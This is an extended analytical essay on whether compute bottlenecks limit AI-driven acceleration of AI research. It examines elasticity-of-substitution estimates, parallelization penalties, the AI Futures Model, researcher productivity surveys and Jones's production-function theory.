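| Sample or method | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
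|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onward | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

Something else, such as researchers getting better at using chips, may have raised both wages and compute per head. The estimate in the last row therefore uses only the part of the relative price that local wages for skilled workers can predict, and the results barely change.

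The same history gives opposite answers depending on how compute is measured. Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers, and companies bought far more compute per researcher, as one would expect if the two were substitutes. But frontier models grew faster than chips got cheaper, so the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. When compute is measured in these experiments, companies spent more on it as it became more expensive, which is consistent with compute and researchers being complements.

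The raw-compute estimate of 2.58 is less solid than it looks. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar throughout, but with different compute prices the estimate falls to 0.89, below the dividing line of 1, though the data can't distinguish it from 1. At a = 0.5, an elasticity of 0.89 implies a ceiling of about 300 times the current effort, which wouldn't bind for a very long time. The estimate from 2020 onward, 1.49, is also within one standard error of 1.

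The regression also leaves out software efficiency, A. If better algorithms let a company get more experiments out of each chip, the input is AE, and the equation for the cost-minimizing choice has an extra term, (σ−1) ln A. A has risen over the same years as the relative price of labor, so omitting this term biases the estimate upward if the true elasticity is above 1 and downward if it is below 1. If A had grown exactly as fast as that relative price, an estimate of 2.58 would correspond to a true elasticity of 1.79.

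### The one-third assumption

The frontier result has a deeper weakness. The regression tries to explain ln(E/L) using ln T as one of the explanatory variables. Since E is always T/3, the quantity on the left is

ln(E/L) = ln T − ln L − ln 3

Training compute is now on both sides of the regression, which accounts for much of the nearly perfect fit (98% of the variation explained). Only headcount is left to explain, so the estimate of −0.10 is exactly the coefficient on the relative price of labor, with the sign reversed, from a regression of headcount on that price and training compute. The estimate uses no data on experiments. It means that at a given level of training compute, a 10% higher relative price of labor went with about 1% more staff.

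The assumption also fixes N at x/3. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge in a footnote that they are in effect holding the number of frontier experiments constant, and that this estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio has changed. Taken literally, the result contradicts itself. If labor and near-frontier experiments worked only in fixed proportions, and the number of experiments never changed, a company would have had no reason to hire anyone. Yet Cunningham and colleagues cite headcount growth of two- to threefold a year at OpenAI and Anthropic from 2022 to 2024. That hiring would make sense only if x had risen just as fast.

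The regression can miss this because it leaves the coefficient on ln T free, whereas the theory requires it to be 1−σ. Imposing this restriction gives a quite different result. With N constant, the elasticity is the growth rate of headcount divided by the growth rate of the relative price of an experiment. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, so if only that affected the price, σ would be between about 0.4 and 0.8. Falling chip prices would raise this estimate, and it would be lower if most of the new staff weren't researchers. This rough calculation still relies on the one-third ratio, but it suggests moderate complementarity rather than fixed proportions.

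Whitfill and Wu see one reason to prefer the frontier version. If raw compute were the right input, adding training compute (T) to the regression shouldn't change the estimate of σ, but it changes it drastically. This test would be informative if someone had measured E separately, but E is computed from T, so adding T would change the estimate whichever version was true.

The reported $3 billion for training covers much more than final runs, but T in the data measures only final runs. Epoch AI's breakdown for the same company and year puts other research and development compute at $4.5 billion and final runs at $500 million, a ratio of about 9, or 27 times the assumed one third. By the same calculation, Denain and Wu's figures imply ratios of about 7 for Z.ai and 3.4 for MiniMax (Cheryl Wu is a coauthor of both studies).

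If the ratio were wrong by the same factor every year, the error would affect only the constant and not σ, but the ratio seems to vary. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, while OpenAI's research and development compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Near-frontier experiments must therefore have become much more plentiful that year. A single large model can change the ratio severalfold, and nobody has a series for it going back to 2014.

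Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. That seems fair for the raw-compute estimate. The frontier estimate is even weaker, because the input whose effect it is supposed to measure does not vary in the data.

### Did scarcer experiments slow progress?

Davidson argues in Forethought's analysis that near-frontier experiments became scarcer over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than companies' total compute, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow down. Progress should have slowed if these experiments were the bottleneck.

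Growth rates that Cunningham and colleagues collected make the premise plausible. Training compute for leading models has grown four to five times a year since 2010, while the world's stock of AI chips has recently grown about 3.3 times a year. If training compute had grown 4.5 times a year and the chip stock 3.3 times a year for ten years, the ratio of chips to the largest training run would have fallen 22-fold. That figure overstates the decline, since the leading companies also took a growing share of the chips. Davidson has a much smaller decline in mind.

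The best defense of the frontier input is that experiments weren't the scarce input ten years ago. Suppose that near-frontier experiments fell tenfold over the decade while research labor grew a thousandfold, the low end of Greenblatt's estimate for frontier AI research since 2012. If the two inputs matter equally today and ρ = −0.4, research effort rose nearly 190-fold, because in the early years there were too few researchers to use the experiments available. Progress could hold up well in such a decade and still be limited by a shortage of experiments in the next. If the inputs instead mattered equally at the start, the same changes would have cut research effort by almost half, which people would have noticed. So the argument against the frontier input works only if experiments were already scarce in the mid-2010s. But a defender has to explain why companies with so few researchers kept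 buying compute that those researchers couldn't put to good use.

A defender of this input can also argue that x rose. Researchers learned to predict the results of large runs from small ones, and a tenfold improvement in that skill would cancel a tenfold fall in E/T. This argument supports the choice of input but undermines much of the conclusion. People raised x by thinking about how to design and read experiments, and a company with abundant AI researchers could do more of that thinking. Labor would then substitute for compute through x, even if N and L were strict complements. Whitfill and Wu treat x as a constant, and a constant x does not affect their estimate of σ.

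There is probably a limit to how high x can go, because some methods help only at large scale. Epoch AI estimates that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cuts the compute large models need by a factor of 10 to 50. Some of the advances Epoch AI tested did nothing for small models or made them worse, so a researcher who saw only small runs would have rejected those advances. Part of the past decade's steady progress may also have come from the growth of training runs, and that growth would stop if chips were held fixed.

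In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its new frontier model, Astra, to high-security environments after early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, according to OpenAI, the chips allocated to Astra-class models in the workloads it analyzed fell by 59%. Allocation to other models rose by 17%, which offset about 85% of the loss. The researchers evidently thought that experiments on other models were worth running, but OpenAI didn't report how much they learned from them compared with the Astra experiments they gave up.

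## Converting AI speed, copies and capability into research labor

In the formulas so far, research labor L is the number of human researchers. Including AI researchers requires converting them into an equivalent number of humans, and that number depends on whether the company gets more AI researchers, faster ones or better ones.

The simplest conversion is to count copies. Whitfill and Wu do this with the term AK/c, which multiplies inference compute K by software efficiency A and divides by c, the compute that one researcher-equivalent needs. Tadepalli's version is more flexible. In it, AI labor per chip grows as A^η, where A is instead the level of AI technology. An η below 1 would mean that advances do less for running AI researchers than for technology in general. At η = 0.5, technology has to improve fourfold to double AI labor per chip.

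Both versions treat c, the compute needed per researcher, as one number, although it varies by task. An AI might match a human programmer using very little compute but be unable to choose a good research direction however long it runs, in which case c would be infinite for that task. A single value of c is an average over tasks, so it becomes inaccurate when the mix of tasks changes.

### More copies or faster thinking

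The parallelization exponent λ penalizes only simultaneous work, in which neither of two researchers can use a result that the other hasn't reached yet. A researcher who thinks twice as fast does the extra work in sequence, so each step can build on the last and the penalty doesn't apply. For n copies that each think s times as fast as a human,

effective labor = s n^λ

With λ = 0.5, 100 times more copies give 10 times the effective labor, while 100 times faster thinking gives up to 100 times.

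The second figure is an upper limit because faster thinking doesn't make experiments finish sooner. If researchers spend a share w of their time waiting for results, thinking 100 times faster multiplies their output by

1/(w + (1−w)/100)

This is about 50 if they wait 1% of the time, 17 at 5% and less than 5 at 20%. At 9% it is 10, no better than having 100 times more copies. A fast AI researcher could start other projects during each wait, but that is parallel work, so the penalty applies again.

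Running a model 100 times as fast takes at least as many chips as running 100 copies, since the faster model also generates 100 times as many tokens a day. So the same inference compute can yield very different amounts of effective labor, depending on how it is split between speed and copies. The scenario from Forethought's interviews has 30 copies of every colleague at 30 times human speed, which is 900 times the cognitive labor. At λ = 0.5, that yields 164 times the effective labor, before accounting for any waiting, while 900 copies at human speed would yield only 30 times.

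The interviewees guessed that AI progress as a whole might be 2 to 20 times faster in this scenario, and they stressed how uncertain they were. A Cobb-Douglas function with a = 0.5 gives a speedup of about 13 for 164 times the labor and 5.5 for 30 times the labor, both within the interviewees' range.

### How many copies can work at once

A constant λ implies that crowding never gets worse, so going from a million copies to 100 million brings the same tenfold gain as going from one to 100. Trammell considers this implausible, so he caps usable research effort at the amount that current tools can divide up and coordinate. Unlike a second factory, which can always double output by making the same goods, a second research team adds almost nothing by writing the same paper.

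He identifies two bottlenecks in AI research. Experiments have serial depth, meaning that many computations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones. More chips let a company run more experiments side by side, but making each experiment shorter requires better technology, such as faster chips. A company also can't test every possible model at once. Even if each parameter of a 10-trillion-parameter model were a single bit, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models.

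The other bottleneck is coordination. A million AI researchers need plans that don't overlap, and they have to learn from one another's results. AI has some advantages over people here, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and context as existing ones, and they can share code and experiment logs without onboarding. Trammell thinks switching from human to AI researchers could cause a large one-time increase in how many can usefully work together. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. In his example, a hundred Einsteins could have been slower to develop quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr. He expects developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more diverse than human ones.

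An intelligence explosion depends on how fast the ceiling rises. If tools for parallel work improve at least as fast as the supply of research effort, the standard models still hold. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than AI technology, an explosion still happens, but later. If they improve just fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

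Trammell says hardly anyone has studied which case applies. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and measuring how much each group achieves in a fixed time.

A METR (2026) survey provides a little evidence about small teams of people. Between February and April, METR asked 349 technical workers how long their last month's work would have taken without AI, and how many copies of themselves, also without AI, their team would need to replace them. With λ = 0.5, someone who answered two months should answer four copies. METR expected higher answers to the question about copies because people lose time coordinating, but found no clear gap. Perhaps a few people can split up work with little loss, or perhaps respondents didn't think about coordination. Either way, the answers don't show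 what happens with a million copies.

### Treating capability as extra copies

A more capable model may do better research with the same compute. Cunningham and colleagues include this in the count of effective AI researchers:

N = K C^γ

K is again inference compute, C is the model's capabilities, and γ sets how many extra copies an improvement in capabilities is worth. C equals e raised to the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. One more ECI point therefore multiplies the number of effective researchers by e^γ.

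Their values for γ, about 0.15 to 0.3, come from estimates of the trade-off between training and inference compute that Villalobos and Atkinson published in a 2023 report for Epoch AI. A developer can often get the same performance from a smaller training run by spending more compute when the model is used, for example by letting it make many attempts at a problem. The value of γ is the percentage of inference compute that 1% more training compute saves, divided by the percentage that it adds to C, which Cunningham and colleagues put at about 6.5%. A γ of 0.15 to 0.3 therefore means that a tenfold larger training run cuts the inference compute needed for the same performance by a factor of roughly 10 to 90.

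With these values, one ECI point is worth 16% to 35% more AI researchers. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, so with the same compute it would do the work of 11 to 120 copies of the older model. Allowing for errors in the estimate would widen this range. Cunningham and colleagues warn that the trade-offs are out of date, and that the two studies used for γ covered different tasks and different generations of models.

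γ may also be higher for research than for benchmark problems. Making many attempts helps most when it is cheap to tell which attempt succeeded. In AI research that often takes an experiment, so a weaker model can't make up for poor ideas just by producing more of them.

Cunningham and colleagues also derive how much research effort rises with capabilities. The elasticity is γS_K, where S_K is the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers. Like the estimates of the compute weight from company budgets, this derivation relies on an input's share of spending being equal to its output elasticity. If S_K is 10%, one more ECI point raises research effort by only about 1.5% to 3%. They calculate that self-sustaining acceleration would require roughly 15%. To reach that, a company would have to spend half its research budget on AI researchers if γ = 0.3, and all of it if γ =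 0.15.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's model divides research ability into coding and research taste, rather than combining them into one count of researchers. Coding gets experiments running sooner, and research taste means choosing good directions and experiments and learning from the results.

The model divides coding into separate tasks. Labor on each task is the number of human coders assigned to it plus the product of the compute assigned to AI coders and their efficiency at that task. A CES function combines the tasks with ρ = −2, which gives an elasticity of substitution of σ = 1/3, so extra work on one task is a poor substitute for missing work on another. If AI did half of the tasks in unlimited quantity and all the human coders moved to the other half, total coding labor would rise only 2.8-fold.

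Next comes the parallelization penalty, with λ around 0.5. The model applies it to coding labor alone, before bringing in compute. Experiment compute has its own diminishing returns, with an exponent of 0.65. A second CES function combines the two into experiment throughput, and research taste multiplies the result:

R = taste × [a(E^0.65)^ρ + (1−a)(L^0.5)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here L is coding labor, and the median value of ρ is −0.155, so labor and compute are mild complements. Returns to scale are well below constant. With a = 0.5 (a value I chose for illustration), ten times the coders and ten times the experiment compute multiply throughput by only about 3.7.

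The effect of the penalties is clearest at the model's first milestone, the Automated Coder, which is reached when a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) report in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that in the model's median case, AI multiplies coding labor by 32 at that point. The parallelization penalty reduces this to 5.7. With experiment compute held fixed, and again at a = 0.5, that 5.7-fold increase raises throughput only about 2.2-fold.

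Taste multiplies the whole term in brackets, so a shortage of experiment compute doesn't limit its effect. A company whose researchers get twice as much out of each experiment makes progress twice as fast with the same chips. In this model, complementarity therefore limits the gains from coding but not from better judgment. In the model's fastest scenarios, improvements in taste alone are enough to make each doubling of capabilities quicker than the last.

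The model assumes that taste varies lognormally among human researchers. In the original version, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile had 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher. AI systems replace the human researchers they surpass, starting with the weakest, and the company's overall taste is the average of everyone who remains, so early gains are small. Averaging probably understates the influence of the best researchers, who may set directions for the whole company.

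In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) mainly revised their forecast of when AI will automate coding, because the length of coding tasks that AI can complete had been doubling faster than they expected. In the August update, Lifland raised his estimate of research taste among top researchers from 3.7 to 4 times the median, and made AI taste improve about 10% faster as effective compute grows. The reason was a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research, in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts' research taste on tasks with checkable answers, according to preliminary results. The update also made the forecasting model simulate training runs explicitly, since a better algorithm can't produce better AI researchers until someone has trained an AI with it. This change made very fast accelerations less likely.

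With the new value, the average human researcher has about 1.1 times the median taste, so a company whose researchers all matched the best would progress about 3.6 times as fast. But some of the researchers Forethought interviewed expected only a small gain from improving how experiments are designed and run. A few opinions like these aren't enough to settle the value of such an important parameter.

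Surveys of researchers can't measure taste beyond the human range. Using the original value of 3.7, and assuming each further standard deviation multiplies taste by the same factor, an AI nine standard deviations above the median would get about 45 times as much from each experiment. Nobody knows whether ideas that good exist. Taste may also depend on experiments more than it does in the formula, because researchers acquire it partly by seeing which experiments work, and what they have learned may become less useful as the field changes.

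### Novices and outstanding researchers

Tadepalli's objection that no number of first-year students could do Alec Radford's research also applies to N = KC^γ, because in that formula a large enough K makes up for any C, however small. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) gives an example of how this substitution can fail. A lab has enough compute for ten large experiments at a time. A very good researcher gets insights from two of them, and a superstar gets insights from three. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much, because they end up with the same two insights.

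Salaries may greatly overstate differences in research ability. Epoch AI estimates that superstar researchers at leading companies earn more than ten times as much as most of their colleagues. A small advantage in ability can lead to a huge difference in pay when one person's work reaches a very large market and a larger number of slightly weaker people can't replace it. Similarly, Usain Bolt won the 100 meters at the 2012 Olympics by only 0.12 seconds but got far more attention than the runner-up.

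Tadepalli separates efficiency, the research done per unit of compute on tasks AI can do, from capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all. More copies help only with tasks AI can do. If AI can do half the tasks and σ = 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, unlimited copies can raise research capacity to at most 5.9 times that of the human researchers alone.

A single number still works within those limits. On a task that both people and AI can do, we can sensibly say how many people a group of AI copies is equivalent to. If AI could do every task, Tadepalli's model would reduce to a simple sum of human and AI labor. For a small improvement to today's models, an elasticity like Cunningham and colleagues' may be accurate enough.

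But the objection also applies within a single task. In Tadepalli's model, an AI either can or cannot do a task, and if it can, enough copies can match any human at it. Choosing the next experiment is one task, and both a novice and Radford can do it. Representing the difference between them requires something like the AI Futures Model's separate multiplier for taste.

### What people report about their own productivity

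The productivity of researchers who already work with AI might help estimate the conversion. METR's survey respondents reported a median 1.4- to 2-fold increase in the value of their work, depending on how the question was asked, and a median threefold increase in speed. On one of the value questions, they put the gain at 1.3-fold in March 2025 and twofold in March 2026, and expected 2.5-fold in March 2027.

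AI can speed up a researcher's tasks by more than it increases the value of their work, because people change what they do when some tasks become faster. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard that would otherwise have taken far longer. The speedup is large, but the dashboard may hardly matter to the project, and the researcher might never have built it without AI.

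People also misjudge the effect of AI on their work. In METR's early-2025 experiment, experienced open-source developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. In the 2026 survey, METR examined seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public results from two of them, and concluded that both were overstating their gains. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier experiment, reported the smallest gains of any group.

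The best-known figure from inside an AI company is the roughly fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic staff reported in a 130-person Slack poll, published in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. In the same document, Anthropic estimates that AI has made its overall progress well under twice as fast. Kwa thinks the two claims differ mainly because overall progress also depends on compute. But he gives labor a weight of 0.55, and at that weight a true fourfold gain would make progress 2.1 times as fast. So either the staff overestimated their gains or labor matters less than that weight implies.

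Kwa's own estimate is based on the eightfold rise in merged code rather than staff opinions, and it hardly depends on how well coding substitutes for other research work. If coding and other research work are complements with σ = 0.5, researchers would have moved much of their time away from coding, so AI must have made each hour of coding 23 times as productive to yield eight times the code. If they are substitutes with σ = 2, researchers would now spend 83% of their time coding, and each hour would only need to be 4.8 times as productive. The overall gain per researcher is between 2.75 and 2.91 in both cases.

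The result is much more sensitive to what the extra code is worth. In METR's early-2025 experiment, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as wordy as before, output rose only 4.4-fold. Kwa gets a gain of between 1.8 and 2.1 when he also allows for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code. His central estimate is higher, at about 2.5, because he doubts that wordiness explains so much of the recent growth.

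Even an accurate figure would measure what people produce with AI's help at their current level of use, not the effective labor that AI supplies. Productivity could double because the models improved or because everyone started running ten agents instead of one, and these are different changes in N = KC^γ. Cunningham and colleagues make a similar point about their elasticity, which requires knowing the effect of one more unit of capability. They suggest measuring it with a randomized trial.

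Another approach is to estimate how fast progress has become and infer the amount of research labor from that. METR had extensive access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, but wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It also reports METR's guess that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

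Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their AI Futures Model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. They stress that this speedup is a much bigger change than making employees 1.7 times as productive. With Kwa's weights and no change in compute, it would require making researchers 2.6 times as productive or, at λ = 0.5, having about seven times as many of them.

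## Whether the elasticity stays fixed as automation proceeds

A sevenfold increase in research labor leaves a company fairly close to its present mix of labor and compute. If labor grew a million-fold relative to compute, the company would probably do research quite differently, yet a CES function assumes that labor would still replace compute as easily as it does now.

Economists who use the function don't take its constant elasticity literally. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, treat it as a helpful starting point. They write that labor and capital may be easier or harder to substitute when labor is abundant, and that the ease of substitution may also change over time for unrelated reasons. Pereira, in *Empirical Essays on the Elasticity of Substitution, Technical Change, and Economic Growth*, estimated the elasticity for Japan, the UK and the US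 with about a century of data for each, and found that it changed over time.

If σ rises to 1 as labor becomes abundant, the ceiling on research effort disappears. If σ falls, a company's research could speed up a great deal at first and then stall.

### Short-run and long-run substitution

The best-developed reason to expect σ to rise comes from the growth economist Charles Jones (not Benjamin Jones, who derived the "speed limit" for research), whose 1995 model of innovation many AI forecasters have adopted. In *Growth, Capital Shares, and a New Perspective on Production Functions*, Jones (2003) tried to resolve a puzzle about whole economies. US income per person had grown at a steady rate for 125 years while equipment kept getting cheaper. In standard growth theory, both trends can continue only if the production function is Cobb-Douglas, which has an elasticity of 1 and keeps capital's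 share of income constant. But most studies put the elasticity between capital and labor below 1, and capital's share had moved a lot in many industries. It fell from 41% in 1960 to 22% in 1996 in US motor vehicle manufacturing, and rose from 13% to 46% in leather.

Jones proposed that σ is low in the short run and equal to 1 in the long run. A firm's current technique suits a particular mix of inputs and works poorly with any other, but given time, the firm can find a technique that suits its new mix. With labor and compute as the inputs, and without Jones's term for general productivity, the function is

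R = [a(E/E\*)^ρ + (1−a)(L/L\*)^ρ]^(1/ρ) × (E\*)^a (L\*)^(1−a)

Here E\* and L\* are the amounts of compute and labor that suit the technique, and ρ is negative. When the company has exactly those amounts, the bracket equals 1 and only the Cobb-Douglas part remains. Suppose a = 0.5 and ρ = −1, and the company's labor grows to a thousand times its original level while its chips stay the same. Research effort doesn't quite double if the company keeps its old technique, but it rises 32-fold if the company switches to one that suits the new mix.

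### An envelope of techniques

An example with invented numbers shows how techniques that each use labor and compute in fixed proportions can together form a production function that allows substitution. Suppose a lab has one unit of compute and knows three ways to do research. With large runs, each unit of research takes one researcher and one unit of compute. With small runs, which researchers have to design and interpret much more carefully, it takes ten researchers and a tenth of a unit of compute. The third way is mostly analysis, with few experiments, and takes 100 researchers and a hundredth of a unit of compute. No technique allows substitution on its own, so σ = 0 for each.

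| Researchers | Large runs | Small runs | Mostly analysis | Best of the three | Cobb-Douglas, a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |

Up to 10,000 researchers, a lab that switches techniques at the right moments keeps returning to the Cobb-Douglas curve. Between the points where it meets the curve, it falls below it, though it can make up some of the difference by using two techniques at once. Adding researchers beyond 10,000 gains the lab nothing until someone finds a fourth technique.

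The numbers in the example lie on a Cobb-Douglas curve by design. Jones showed that techniques found at random would also trace out such a curve if their quality follows a Pareto distribution, in which the share of techniques above a threshold falls by the same factor every time the threshold doubles. Each technique has a random research output per researcher and a random output per unit of compute, both measured relative to the worst possible technique. Among N techniques, about N p^(−u) q^(−v) reach at least p per researcher and q per unit of compute, where u and v set how rare good techniques are.

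To produce R, a lab needs a technique with p of at least R/L and q of at least R/E. The most it can produce is roughly the R at which only one technique still qualifies:

N (R/L)^(−u) (R/E)^(−v) = 1

Solving for R gives

R = N^(1/(u+v)) L^(u/(u+v)) E^(v/(u+v))

This is a Cobb-Douglas function with a compute weight of v/(u+v). Jones derives the same form more rigorously, using the statistics of extreme values. In a simulation with 300 random techniques, the weight on capital was 0.336, close to the one-third that the theory predicted.

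The result depends heavily on the distribution. Jones (2005), in *The Shape of Production Functions and the Direction of Technical Change*, defends the Pareto assumption by pointing out that models of searching for ideas need it to produce steady growth. This supports the assumption for whole economies over a century, but much more weakly for methods of AI research. *A new class of production functions* shows that even very slight changes to Jones's assumptions overturn the Cobb-Douglas result. For example, he assumes that a technique's two numbers are independent. The long-run σ can instead be below 1 if techniques that use compute well also tend to use labor well, or above 1 if techniques usually save one input by wasting the other.

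The formula holds through a million-fold increase in labor only if the lab also has a very large stock of techniques. Suppose u and v are both 2, and the lab starts with equal amounts of labor and compute in the units above. With a million techniques, the formula holds until labor has grown about a thousandfold and output about 32-fold. By then the lab is using the technique that gets the most from compute, and that technique can't use any more labor, so output stops rising. For the formula to hold until labor has grown a million-fold, the lab would need about a trillion techniques.

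### Redesigning AI research

In Forethought's analysis of compute bottlenecks, Davidson uses Jones's account to argue that estimates of σ from other industries are too low for AI research. If millions of AI researchers arrived at a company at once, progress might not speed up much at first, because the company would still do research in ways that suit scarce labor. Then it would reorganize to use less compute and more thought. An economy may need years or decades to reorganize this way, but Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might need only days or weeks. An outside observer would hardly notice the short-run bottleneck and would conclude that ρ is close to 0.

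Davidson also objects that CES assumes research is only as strong as its weakest link, while a company may have several routes to better AI and need only one of them to work. Besides running smaller and better experiments, it might improve scaffolding, the software around a trained model that lets it use tools and break up long tasks. It might also have its models generate data for training their successors. Each route has its own ρ, and the company will end up using the one that makes the best use of abundant labor.

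This argument is stronger than it may seem, because a route that is useless today can still matter later. Suppose the main route has a = 0.5 and ρ = −0.4, which caps it at 5.7 times today's effort. A second route is Cobb-Douglas but currently yields only a tenth as much. The company has no reason to use it until labor has grown about 2,600-fold. With a million times the labor, the second route yields 100 times today's effort and the main route yields 5.6 times. Someone who correctly measured σ as 0.71 at today's mix would have predicted a ceiling far below what the company later achieved.

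But the routes have to be substitutes for each other. Cunningham and colleagues give an example of two necessary processes whose compute requirements add up. Reducing the compute that one process needs helps less and less, because the other soon accounts for almost all of the total. If better AI needs progress in both training methods and scaffolding, abundant labor on scaffolding alone is limited in the same way, and the weakest-link description still applies.

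Davidson extends the argument to an extreme case with a thought experiment he believes came from Greenblatt. A company with infinitely many AI researchers could have them do the arithmetic of a neural network in their heads, and so run experiments without any experiment compute. Labor can then replace compute completely, so a CES function with negative ρ can't hold strictly at that extreme.

That establishes very little about any amount of labor a company could have. An AI researcher's thinking also runs on chips. A model with 100 billion parameters performs roughly 200 billion operations to produce one token, so even if it needed only one token per multiplication, it would use about 200 billion times as much computation as multiplying directly. A company with a fixed number of chips would always do better to run the experiment than to have AI researchers work through its arithmetic. Working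 through the arithmetic adds a fourth technique to the three, one that needs no experiment compute but an absurd number of researchers, and the curve stays the same until labor reaches that number. Researchers can save compute much more practically by reasoning about an experiment's result without reproducing its arithmetic, but only as far as their theories are reliable.

### When the easy savings run out

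The skeptic in Davidson's analysis grants that abundant labor would make experiments more efficient, but expects these gains to stop once the company has fully optimized its experiments. After that, the skeptic argues, more thinking wouldn't help, and each new idea would take more experiments than the last.

Some savings have obvious limits. Cunningham and colleagues mention kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. If kernels run at 50% of a chip's theoretical efficiency, further work can at most double their speed. Other savings come from dropping experiments that didn't need to be large. More and more of the remaining questions will then require large runs, such as whether a method that fails in small models works in big ones.

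Suppose that labor can replace compute as easily as in Cobb-Douglas with a = 0.5 until each unit of compute yields ten times as much research as today, and not at all afterward. With compute fixed, a hundred times the labor then raises output tenfold, and so does a million times the labor. A company that measured σ during the first hundredfold increase in labor would find σ = 1 throughout. If it extrapolated, it would predict that a million times the labor raises output a thousandfold, which is 100 times too high. This is the reverse of the two-route example, and a company can't tell from data on today's mix which of the two cases it is in.

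Jones's account also leaves out the difficulty of finding new techniques, because his simulation assumes that the number of known techniques grows by 10% a period. In AI research, finding them often requires experiments. A lab that wants to replace large runs with small ones needs some large runs to check that the small ones predict their results correctly. Until the new technique works, the old bottleneck still limits the search for it.

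If the search follows the same short-run function as other research, with a = 0.5 and ρ = −0.4, it can go at most 5.7 times as fast as today. A redesign that would take the present staff two years would take at least four months. Finishing in two weeks would require a 52-fold speedup. Davidson's "days or weeks" is more plausible for changes that need few new experiments. AI researchers could rewrite inefficient code almost immediately and use records of past experiments to test rules for stopping new ones early.

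### Changing σ or changing weights

Research can also become less dependent on compute without any change in σ if the weights in the CES function move. In Tadepalli's model, automation shifts weight from human labor to the compute that runs AI researchers as AI learns to do more tasks, while σ stays at 0.61. Complements normally imply a ceiling, but here the ceiling rises whenever the weights move, so the model allows a self-sustaining acceleration with σ fixed below 1. Tadepalli also let σ vary from 0 to 0.83 and found that learning its exact value would remove only about 2% of the uncertainty over whether an acceleration occurs. That range stops short of 1, so the result does not cover the case where σ rises to 1.

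The same distinction applies to labor and experiments, and the two kinds of change can look identical in data. Suppose a company's labor grows 100-fold relative to its compute. With ρ = −0.4 and the weight on compute fixed at 0.5, compute's share of research spending should rise from 50% to 86%. If it stays at 50% instead, two explanations fit equally well. Either σ is really 1, or ρ is still −0.4 but the weight on compute has fallen from 0.5 to 0.14 because the company now works on problems that need fewer experiments. The two explanations give different predictions if labor grows another 100-fold while compute stays fixed. Under the first, research effort rises tenfold. Under the second, if the weights stop changing, it rises 3.9-fold, and no amount of additional labor could raise it more than 5.7-fold.

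Economists have run into this problem before. Jones cites Pol Antràs, who noted that estimates of σ close to 1 typically come from time-series studies that ignore technological change, and that this omission biases the estimates toward 1.

An experiment could separate the two explanations, because everyone has the same technology, and therefore the same weights, on a given day. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and experiment compute, possibly using AI labor instead of human labor to save money. Testing several very different mixes would show whether σ is the same at each. The teams would need time to change how they work, since a trial of a few weeks would mostly measure the short-run elasticity. Repeating the trial a year later would show whether the weights had changed.

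### What spending shares should do

Spending is easier to observe than output, and the theories make different predictions about it. In the table, a company starts with equal spending on labor and compute. Labor then becomes 100 times cheaper relative to compute, and the company can adjust its mix of the two.

| Case | Compute's share of research spending |
|---|---|
| σ fixed at 0.5 | Rises to 91% |
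| σ fixed at 1 | Stays at 50% |
| σ fixed at 2 | Falls to 1% |
| Jones's techniques | Rises under each technique, then drops back when a new one arrives |
| Easy savings run out | Stays near 50%, then climbs toward 100% |
| σ fixed at 0.5, weight moving toward labor | Rises less, stays level or falls |

Trammell and Korinek state that, as a general rule, when inputs are complements with fixed weights, the share of the slowest-growing input tends to 1. A compute share that climbed steadily while AI labor became cheaper would therefore be good evidence of a bottleneck. A level share would be harder to interpret, since it fits three of the rows. Even a climb lasting several years could be temporary if Jones is right. In his simulation, output per worker grows at a steady average rate while capital's share repeatedly drifts down and jumps back up.

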